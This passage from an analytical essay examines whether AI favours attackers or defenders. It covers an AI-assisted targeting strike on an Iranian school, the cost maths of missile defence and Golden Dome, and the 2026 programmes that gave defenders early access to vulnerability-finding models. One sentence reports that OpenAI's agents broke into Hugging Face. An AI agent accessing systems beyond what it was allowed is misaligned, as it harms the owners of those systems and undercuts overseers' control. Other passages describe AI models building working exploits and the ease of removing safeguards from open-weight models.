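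On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016. The school also had its own website.

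The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first attack had left too little time to check targets. They also blamed old intelligence, heavy reliance on AI and cuts to the teams that protect civilians, which never reviewed the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

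Maven's own role is less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. The public evidence doesn't show that an AI system chose the school independently, and former military officials have blamed people for giving Maven outdated data. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some American staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

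A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. This finding concerns American conduct and doesn't settle how much AI contributed. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### More checks or more targets

Extra resources might have prevented the Minab strike if the military had used them to check targets. Reviewing each of the first 1,000 targets for an hour would have taken 125 people one eight-hour day, a small effort in a war of that size. A simple link between two databases might have been enough.

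Using the same resources to attack faster has the opposite effect. If one target record in a hundred is out of date, a list of 1,000 targets contains about ten mistakes and a list of 13,000 contains about 130. A faster planning system doesn't correct these mistakes and only gets to them sooner. If reviewers catch nine mistakes in ten, the longer list leads to about 13 wrongful strikes instead of 130.

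The checks have to draw on different information, just as repeated looks at a launcher do. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine intelligence for signs that a target is unsuitable. These could catch contradictions that a tired analyst would miss, but they may repeat an error if every record they consult contains it. The school's website was an independent source. There is no sign that Iran tried to deceive anyone about the building, but an opponent that trains to mislead AI would create such errors on purpose and try to corrupt the checks as well.

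A resource advantage makes false alarms easier to tolerate when the response is mild. Sending an interceptor after a decoy wastes an interceptor, but bombing a suspected launch site may kill the people living there.

Missed threats are a bigger problem for Drexler's plan, because one hidden workshop could make the defenders' estimate of an opponent's maximum strength too low. More cameras of the same kind won't find an underground workshop, but inspectors might if the opponent let them in.

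## How much more a defender must spend: missiles and drones

A missile in flight is easier to find than a launcher under a camouflage net, because its motor is hot and bright. The defender then has to stop it, and keep stopping missiles for as long as the attacker can afford to build them. Drexler's plan relies on having so many interceptors that the quality of each one matters less. Whether a country could afford enough interceptors depends heavily on what they have to stop.

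### Nitze's test

In the 1980s President Reagan wanted to build a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". In a speech in February 1985, Paul Nitze, one of his arms control advisers, said that the defences had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin" before they could be deployed (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Nitze argued that defences that couldn't survive an attack would tempt the other side to strike them first, and that adding defences had to be cheap enough that the other side gained nothing by adding missiles (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

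The cost-exchange ratio turns the condition about cost into a number. Write k for this ratio:

k = what the defender pays to defeat one more missile ÷ what that missile costs the attacker

If a missile costs $10 million and stopping it takes three interceptors at $5 million each, k, the defender's cost divided by the attacker's, is 1.5. The attacker can add 100 missiles for $1 billion and force the defender to spend $1.5 billion. Defence passes Nitze's test only when k is below 1.

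A much richer defender can fail Nitze's test and still win. Suppose it must spend k dollars to counter each dollar the attacker spends on missiles. If its budget is R times the attacker's, it can counter every missile as long as R is at least k. With an R of 100 and a k of 1.5, that would take 1.5 per cent of its budget. Nitze had in mind the Soviet Union, which could sustain an arms race, so a k above 1 was a serious warning.

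Protecting American presidents is an everyday example of a defence that fails the test. Accurate long-range rifles are cheap and easy to get, but *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* argues that we should not expect many more assassinations as a result, because the Secret Service adapts. Guarding a president costs vastly more than a rifle, but the government can afford it because it is much richer than a lone gunman and few people try to kill a president.

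The price of an interceptor can be a poor guide to k. Suppose the attacker can choose among 20 cities, and each interceptor can protect only the city where it stands. If the attacker adds one missile, it could target any of the 20, so the defender needs three more interceptors in every city. The defender has to buy 60 interceptors instead of three, which raises k from 1.5 to 30.

Estimates of k were already far apart in 1985. A Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 per cent as much as the American shield, which implies a k of 50 to 100. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* dismissed this as extreme and argued that costs would change with technology. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the United States never built the shield.

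### A thousand missiles

Suppose that M missiles attack at once, the defender fires s interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a chance p of hitting. If the interceptors' failures are independent, the average number of missiles that get through is

M × (1 − p)^s

The table uses 1,000 missiles and interceptors that hit 80 per cent of the time.

| Shots at each missile | Interceptors needed | Missiles that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
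|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | almost zero |
| 2 | 2,000 | 40 | almost zero |
| 3 | 3,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 6 | 6,000 | 0.064 | 94% |

Adding interceptors is very effective, because each further thousand stops four-fifths of the missiles that would otherwise get through. If the warheads are conventional, four shots at each missile are enough, since the one or two that still get through won't decide a war.

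Firing four shots at each nuclear missile would still leave an 80 per cent chance that at least one warhead explodes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, warns that a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. The panel adds that a defence against nuclear missiles protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but rivals start responding to it immediately.

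A shared fault would undo much of this. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in the tracking software makes every interceptor miss. With four shots at each missile, the average number getting through rises from 1.6 to about 52, because all 1,000 missiles get through in one attack out of 20. Firing 40 interceptors at each missile would reduce the average only to 50.

Decoys are a cheaper way to defeat the same defence. If each missile releases nine decoys that the defender can't tell from the warhead, the defender faces 10,000 objects. Its 4,000 interceptors are enough for one shot at 40 per cent of them, so about 680 warheads get through. To fire four shots at every object, the defender would need 40,000 interceptors, against the attacker's 9,000 decoys. These decoys can be very light in space, because without air resistance a balloon follows the same path as a warhead.

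An attacker can also strike the defences first. If it destroys half of the 4,000 interceptors, two shots remain for each missile and 40 get through. If it destroys the radars that guide them, the number of interceptors hardly matters.

### When both sides build more

As both sides' resources grow, the attacker may gain at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides have few resources, the attacker can't find many of the defender's gaps, so growth on both sides mainly helps the attacker find more of them. Once the defender has enough resources to close nearly all its gaps, further growth lets it close the rest, leaving the attacker none to find. In an article for War on the Rocks, they give the example of software flaws, all of which a defender may eventually find and repair.

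A simple example has the same shape. Suppose low-flying drones can reach a city by ten mountain routes. Each side has a chance x of finding any given route, and the defender blocks every route it finds. The attacker gets through if it knows of at least one route that the defender has missed:

chance of a way in = 1 − [1 − x(1 − x)]^10

If both sides find 10 per cent of the routes, the attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a way in. That chance rises to 94 per cent if both find half the routes, returns to 61 per cent if both find 90 per cent, and falls below 10 per cent if both find 99 per cent. The attacker's chance rises and then falls sharply even though both sides search equally well throughout.

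The defender makes these later gains only if the number of routes is limited and the attacker cannot open new ones faster than the defender can close them. The defender must also be able to block each route it finds, and each block must hold however many drones arrive.

Interceptors usually fail the last condition because each can be used only once. If both sides in the missile example become ten times larger, 10,000 missiles face 40,000 interceptors. The defender still fires four shots at each missile, but 16 missiles get through instead of 1.6. To keep the number at 1.6, the defender would have to fire between five and six shots at each missile. Growth on both sides therefore makes a nuclear shield harder to maintain, even if the defender keeps the same numerical advantage.

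Lanchester's square law, which RAND used to compare jets with drones, describes battles in which the weapons on both sides can keep firing at each other. Let A and D be the numbers of attacking and defending weapons, and a and d their effectiveness. Each side loses weapons at a rate that depends on how many the other side still has:

rate of attacking losses = d × D

rate of defending losses = a × A

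These two equations keep the difference aA² − dD² constant throughout the battle, which is where the squares in the law come from.

Suppose 1,000 attacking drones face 1,300 defending drones of equal quality. If the defenders fight together, they win with about 830 left, because 1,300² − 1,000² is roughly 830². But if they guard two cities with 650 drones each, the attackers can fight one group at a time, beating the first with about 760 left and the second with about 390. The defender loses all its drones despite starting with 30 per cent more. Here too, knowing where the attack was going could have reversed the result.

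The square law doesn't apply to interceptors fired at missiles. An interceptor can destroy only one missile, and the missile doesn't shoot back at the interceptors that haven't been fired yet. Twice as many interceptors can therefore stop about twice as many missiles, not four times as many. The law is more relevant when drones fight other drones or attack the batteries and radars that defend against them.

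### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a new national missile shield that the government now calls Golden Dome. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, a War on the Rocks article by two chairs of the physicists' study, describes a system with layers on the ground, at sea and in space. The system is meant to stop ballistic and cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders, aircraft and drones from any adversary, including Russia and China.

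The most ambitious part is a large fleet of armed satellites. They would attack an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while its rocket motor is burning. This avoids the problem of decoys because the missile hasn't released any yet. Other interceptors would attack warheads as they coast through space or re-enter the atmosphere.

AI would help track missiles and coordinate the satellites. One proposed system, Booz Allen Hamilton's Brilliant Swarms, would have 1,000 to 2,000 small satellites that communicate in real time and act as both sensors and interceptors. The company suggested that AI-based tracking would let the satellites fire very early.

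The government has not published a full design, so independent analysts have estimated the cost of versions of what Trump's order seems to require. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion to build and run for 20 years, nearly seven times the $175 billion that Trump first announced (Defense One, *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*, 2026). Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites an American Enterprise Institute estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years.

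The system CBO priced is much smaller than the one Trump wants. It includes 7,800 armed satellites and three ground sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The satellites could engage only about ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. CBO's Mosher says in the magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* that his office had in mind a fairly large North Korean attack or a modest one from Russia or China.

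General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes him objecting that outside analysts simply multiply the cost of older systems. His figure covers a shorter period than CBO's and may also cover a smaller system. The armed satellites account for $743 billion of CBO's total, so without them it would be about $448 billion.

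The government may well leave the satellites out of the final design. Guetlein told Congress in April that this was possible, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). That month the Space Force signed contracts with 12 companies to develop prototypes, but it has since dropped several from parts of the competition. Citing Bloomberg, Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* reports that SpaceX is no longer competing to write the coordinating software, and Booz Allen is no longer competing to launch interceptors from satellites. Lockheed Martin and Anduril are among those still competing. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, also doubt that the shield is necessary or affordable.

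Golden Dome's initial aims are more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect and improve existing weapons. It should deter a small attack by a country such as North Korea, or a surprise strike meant to kill America's leaders. A second stage in 2035 would add new technology, such as directed-energy weapons. Congress had provided roughly $22.9 billion by April 2026. Even the limited system that CBO priced could lead Russia and China to build more missiles.

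### Hundreds of interceptors for each missile

An armed satellite has to fly low enough to reach a missile within minutes, but a low satellite can't stay above one place, so most of the fleet is out of range at any moment. CBO's design needs 7,800 satellites to keep about 20 within range, or one in 390, which is enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. The rest can't help, just as most interceptors can't when each can guard only its own city.

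The physicists' study calculated that stopping one liquid-fuelled North Korean missile, the Hwasong-15, would take about 400 interceptors in orbit if they fired almost automatically. Stopping four launched together would take 1,600, or 2,200 if commanders had 30 seconds to decide. Stopping ten with the same decision time would take 5,500, so each additional missile would require roughly another 550 interceptors.

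The study estimates that such a missile costs about $20 million, based on American prices. It also gives a much lower price for putting equipment in orbit, based on the Starlink communications network, which SpaceX expected to build for about $3 million a tonne. The table gives the average cost of matching each missile in a ten-missile salvo.

| Basis of the estimate | Satellites per missile | Cost to the defender | k |
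|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society | 550 | $10–18 billion | 500–900 |
| CBO, first set of satellites | 780 | $17 billion | about 860 |
| American Physical Society's satellites at Starlink's price | 550 | $1 billion | about 50 |

The study rounds the ratio up to 1,000. Newer solid-fuelled missiles raise it further because they burn out sooner. The study estimates that stopping one would cost about four times as much as stopping a Hwasong-15, so k would be about 200 even at Starlink's price. Armed satellites are also likely to cost more than communications satellites, because they need sensors, powerful thrusters and very high reliability.

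These ratios assume that the attacker, which chooses the timing, launches its missiles together from one region. If it spread the launches over several hours, different satellites would pass overhead and the defender could use more of its fleet.

The United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's income. At the higher prices, if both sides spent the same share of their income, that advantage would be only just enough to defend against liquid-fuelled missiles, and not enough for solid-fuelled ones. A hundredfold advantage would be too small for either type. Russia and China are far richer than North Korea and already have hundreds of missiles, so the United States' economic advantage over them would be far too small.

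The satellites would also need regular replacement. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's estimate that each would cost $22 million and last about five years before air resistance brought it down. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites. Cheaper rockets would help very little, because launches make up less than 5 per cent of the total cost. Ground-based interceptors can last 20 years or more, but they have to deal with decoys.

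### Less than two minutes

The timing of a single interception shows why faster analysis has limited benefit. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) considers a solid-fuelled missile whose motor burns for 180 seconds. Satellites need about 30 seconds to detect it reliably, and the defender needs another 15 to work out roughly where it is going. If commanders then take 30 seconds to decide, 105 seconds of burn remain. The interceptor has to hit at least five seconds before the motor stops, which leaves 100 seconds for its flight.

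In the first version of Brilliant Swarms, satellites fly in groups of five, and an interceptor may have to travel 955 kilometres. Wright assumes that it accelerates at 15 times the force of gravity. Even if it did so for the full 100 seconds, it would cover only about 735 kilometres, and a better computer couldn't increase that distance.

Spreading the satellites evenly reduces the distance to about 510 kilometres, although some places would then have only one interceptor within reach. It still has to gain a great deal of speed, and the rocket equation makes this expensive:

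starting mass = final mass × e^(gain in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

The mass grows exponentially with the speed the interceptor must gain. With no time for a human decision, the interceptor must gain 4.4 kilometres per second, and Wright estimates the mass of the whole satellite at 855 kilograms. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the required gain to 6.6 kilometres per second and the satellite's mass to 2,490 kilograms, nearly three times as much.

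Wright doubts that firing so early would work, which weakens this argument for letting AI decide. At 45 seconds the defender still knows little about what kind of missile it faces or where the missile is heading, so it might waste one of its few interceptors on a harmless launch. The interceptor would also need more fuel to correct its course, which would add back some of the mass saved by firing early.

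Brilliant Swarms was supposed to use satellites of only 40 to 80 kilograms. Wright calculates that the part that hits the missile would weigh about 95 kilograms with its fuel, even without the rocket that carries it there. The attacker can also leave less time for interception by using faster-burning missiles, which American defence studies found could burn out in under a minute. If a missile's motor burned for a full 60 seconds, an interceptor fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch would have only ten seconds to reach it.

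### Stocks and drones in recent wars

Defence by quantity is much more practical against conventional weapons. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages, and the few that get through rarely do decisive damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* points out that neither this record nor the defence of Israel against Iran's ballistic missiles is evidence that Golden Dome would work.

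Even conventional defence can use up interceptors faster than factories replace them. Press reports suggested that the United States fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. That was roughly a quarter of its stock. At the same rate, the rest would have lasted about five more weeks. In a short war the size of a country's budget matters less than what is already in its warehouses:

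days of defence = interceptors in stock ÷ (missiles per day × shots at each)

A defender with 600 interceptors that faces 25 missiles a day and fires two interceptors at each can hold out for 12 days. Firing four at each lets fewer missiles through but uses up the stock in six days. According to War on the Rocks, even several interceptors fired at one medium-range missile didn't guarantee a hit in the recent war in the Middle East. Real defenders may therefore have to choose between taking more damage now and running out of interceptors sooner.

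Drones make the cost problem worse if the defender uses the wrong weapon. Common estimates put the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine at $20,000 to $50,000 each, and a modern Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. Using a Patriot against a $40,000 drone gives a k of 100. Guetlein says that American defences, too, can't rely on multimillion-dollar interceptors as the long-term answer to much cheaper weapons.

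Ukraine has responded with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and hits a third of the time, destroying the same $40,000 attack drone takes three interceptors on average and costs $9,000. That makes k about 0.23, so the defence easily passes Nitze's test. But these interceptors have a short range, so Ukraine needs many crews and sensors along the routes that attackers might take. They also can't stop ballistic missiles, which Russia can combine with drones in one attack.

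A defender can save interceptors by destroying missiles before launch. If one launcher would have fired ten missiles, and stopping each takes three $5 million interceptors, bombing that launcher saves $150 million in interceptors. This is clearly worth the money for a country already at war. Between nuclear powers, however, destroying missiles before launch is counterforce, and a large stock of weapons suited to it would make a rival fear a first strike.

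### What AI could make cheaper

AI could make interceptors cheaper to design and build, but this improves k only if the defender's costs fall by a larger proportion than the attacker's. If automated factories cut the price of both interceptors and missiles by 90%, k stays the same. A defender that gets the factories first could build up a large stock of interceptors before the attacker catches up, which could be decisive against a gang or a small state.

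Better aiming helps the defender more directly. If each interceptor hit 95 per cent of the time instead of 80, firing two at each of 1,000 missiles would let 2.5 through on average. That is nearly as good as firing four at the lower rate, and it would take 2,000 interceptors instead of 4,000. For Ukraine's small interceptors, raising the hit rate from one in three to two in three would halve the cost of each drone destroyed. Image models like those that already steer Ukrainian drones through jamming could help raise hit rates.

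Faster analysis can also prevent waste. In the example with four shots at 80 per cent, the defender fires all 4,000 interceptors at once. If it could check the result of each shot before firing the next, it would use about 1,250 on average and let no more missiles through:

1,000 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008) = 1,248

Checking whether an interceptor has hit its target takes time, so a defender gets only one chance during the boost phase. An ICBM's warhead then coasts through space for 20 minutes or more, which is long enough to try again. During that time, however, the defender must distinguish the warhead from decoys. AI might be able to do this if the sensors detect some difference, perhaps in how an object cools or turns, but the attacker can use AI to design decoys that hide that difference.

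The other limits are physical. AI can't keep a low-orbit satellite above North Korea, bring a missile closer to it, or slow down a missile that burns out in three minutes. An attacker can also avoid the shield. The physicists' study lists nuclear-armed underwater drones, cruise missiles and short-range missiles fired from ships off the American coast. Satellites built to intercept ICBMs would do little against any of these.

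## What happened when cyber defenders got the strongest models first

An early lead should be worth more in cyber defence than in missile defence, because a software repair protects every computer that installs it, while an interceptor can stop only one missile. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders such a lead by giving them first use of the companies' strongest models for finding software flaws. This is the closest thing yet to a real trial of the early preparation that Drexler proposes.

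### Glasswing and Daybreak

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely.

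OpenAI's Daybreak programme relies more on varying how much models will do for each user than on withholding the models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer blocks on security work, while Daybreak Red gives security researchers specialised models. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2 per cent with Blue access and 1.5 per cent without it. Participants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and attest that their work is authorised.

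In September OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Selected Daybreak organisations got Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that ordinary customers would follow within days. OpenAI left the full cyber abilities out of the ordinary version and gave them to a small group of testers that, according to Fortune (2026), included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and repair flaws, for selected Red customers.

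Governments allied with the United States have access too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry.

The lower level of Daybreak is easy to enter. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz interviewed Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur and hobbyist security researcher, who said he joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then asked the model to look for flaws in code he already knew, and within two hours it found a severe one affecting Ubuntu, a widely used Linux operating system. This access helps independent defenders, but it would also help an attacker with a convincing licence.

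### Using up the flaws

The case for giving defenders a head start is that any program has a finite number of flaws. Suppose an attacker's model could find 100 flaws in a web browser. If the defender finds and fixes the same 100 first, the attacker's model finds nothing, however many copies the attacker runs. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to favour the defender eventually.

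The argument holds only if attackers and defenders find mostly the same flaws. A 2026 hacking contest in Berlin suggests that they often do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before the contest, Mozilla fixed a flaw in its Firefox browser that had been found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn. If the fix was the reason, all five had relied on that flaw.

Anthropic's public ledger of its findings supports the same conclusion. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an outside count by a security company, shows that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between early September and early November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Attackers can also find flaws during that wait.

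How many flaws can be found depends on how good the searcher is. Mozilla fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview on one version of Firefox, and kept hardening the browser with several generations of models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 that Mozilla rated high severity. The rise was steeper for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. On the same test system, GPT-5.6 Sol built working attacks for 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber for 948, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

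The argument could still hold despite these results if attackers stay behind. An attacker six months behind has roughly the model that defenders had six months ago, so defenders only need to have fixed the flaws that the older model could find. In the Linux example, this would be about 166 flaws instead of 948. Defenders would have to repeat the work with every new model, and programmers would have to add flaws no faster than others fix them.

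### Fast finding and slow repair

In the first month, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real and 62.4 per cent to be both real and serious. If the 62.4 per cent rate holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

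Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced patches. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so a volunteer who could handle only one at a time would fix about eight in four months.

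VulnCheck's count suggests that the backlog has grown. By 2 November, Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 findings of all severities and marked only 217 as fixed, about 0.6 per cent. The ledger almost certainly misses some repairs. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that it showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. Even if the true November figure is also about double, repairs would cover little more than 1 per cent of the findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds the low number of patches strange and objects that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for others to check its claims.

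Some of the findings don't need urgent repair. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. In October, Anthropic introduced a scanner for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of its 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

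Other reviews have had better results. OpenAI cites a European study of 27 software projects in which maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 reports they assessed. The difference may come from which projects were chosen or how much people checked the reports beforehand. Either way, someone has to check each report, and in a small project that is often the person who would write the next patch.

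Repair is much faster when an organisation owns the code and can pay people to fix it. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme to give open-source projects similar support. Security engineers review findings and help write patches, so maintainers receive less unchecked work. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for organisations such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure.

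The Linux project shows that repair can lag far behind discovery even with this kind of help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours and built attacks on 948 that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per working attack. The agents also wrote a patch for each flaw. When the scan and the manual analysis ended after ten days, Linux's maintainers had accepted 61 patches and 43 more were on the way.

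### How long the head start lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations of multistep cyberattacks. By 13 May, five weeks after Glasswing's launch, Schneier (2026) had reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 was already generally available. OpenAI says its later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed a 32-step simulation called "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5.

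Defenders kept some advantage after GPT-5.5's release because OpenAI's safeguards block many requests that could help an attacker. Open-weight models are a bigger threat to the head start because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. In July 2026 the institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between early August and early November. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that several companies have released open-weight models with cyber capabilities since OpenAI began restricting its own.

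The lag sets the rate at which defenders need to work:

repairs needed per month = flaws to repair ÷ months of head start

| | Needed per month with a 4-month head start | Needed per month with a 7-month head start | Observed rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 948 flaws | 237 | 135 | about 180 |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, about 3,900 serious flaws | 975 | 557 | about 90 |

If Linux maintainers keep up the pace of the first ten days, they will finish in a little over five months. That is soon enough if open models are seven months behind, but not if they are four months behind. The other observed rate comes from Anthropic's count of patches, which rose from 97 in late May to 421 in early September. At that pace, patching the serious flaws alone would take about three and a half years, and probably longer, since the 421 patches include minor flaws. These projects would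 have to work six to eleven times faster to finish before open models catch up.

A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details, to give users time to update. If users need all of that time, a four-month head start leaves only about 75 days to check and fix flaws, and Linux's maintainers would need to fix nearly 380 a month. Delay becomes more dangerous once the details are public. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, OpenAI expects that even less capable models may then be able to build working attacks.

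A hundredfold advantage in computing power would therefore have done little for most of these projects. It would have lengthened the list of known flaws, but the same few people would still have had to work through it. More computing power will help with repair only as maintainers come to trust AI to check reports, write patches and test that the patches don't break anything else.

### Attacks so far

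By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of those flaws. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the head start worked. Attackers may have had no use for many of the flaws, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have used if Anthropic hadn't looked for them.

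The best evidence of a direct benefit comes from Poland, where the national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik issued fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed, so in this case the defenders were catching up with attackers.

Attackers also have AI. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Restricting customers' access cannot prevent every attack either, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

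### Software with a mathematical proof

Drexler's hope for provably secure software goes further than patching individual flaws. A proof can rule out whole classes of flaws, including those that no model has found yet. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its main proof, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues published in 2009, shows that about 8,700 lines of code do what a precise specification requires. Later work extended the proof to the machine code on some processors and showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing data without permission.

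The 948 Linux flaws broke this kind of protection. If seL4's assumptions hold and its owner has set the permissions correctly, an ordinary program can't take control of the kernel, no matter how skilled the program's author is.

The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves as its designers describe, that certain start-up code is correct, and that attached devices can't write to memory without control. It doesn't cover the applications that run on seL4, so a banking program could still send money to the wrong account. It also doesn't rule out information leaking through how long operations take. A computer can therefore still be hacked even if some of its software is unhackable in the ways that its proof covers.

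The main obstacle to such proofs has been the amount of work they take. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the methods and tools. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, so proving all of it at the same effort per line would take some 92,000 person-years. OpenAI's agents judged that only about 7 per cent of the code was both important for security and within an ordinary user's reach. Proving that part would still take about 6,400 person-years. If AI reduced the work a hundredfold, it would take 64 person-years, which a large company could easily fund. But Linux's designers didn't write it with proof in mind, so each line would probably take more work than in seL4.

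AI is well suited to writing these proofs because nobody has to trust the model. A small checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the model can make thousands of attempts without taking up maintainers' time. People still have to decide what the software should do, and a valid proof of the wrong requirement doesn't make it secure. It is uncertain how far AI had reduced the total cost by late 2026, and a proved replacement for Linux was still a long way off. OpenAI's Linux project produced patches but did not prove that no flaws remained. For now, it is more realistic to run ordinary programs on top of a small proved kernel, so that a break-in to one doesn't spread to the others.

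### Missiles and armies

Many of the advantages software defenders have don't exist in physical defence. They can copy a patch to another million computers for almost nothing, while an air force has to pay for every interceptor. A repaired flaw also stays repaired, whereas shooting down a missile doesn't stop the enemy from building another.

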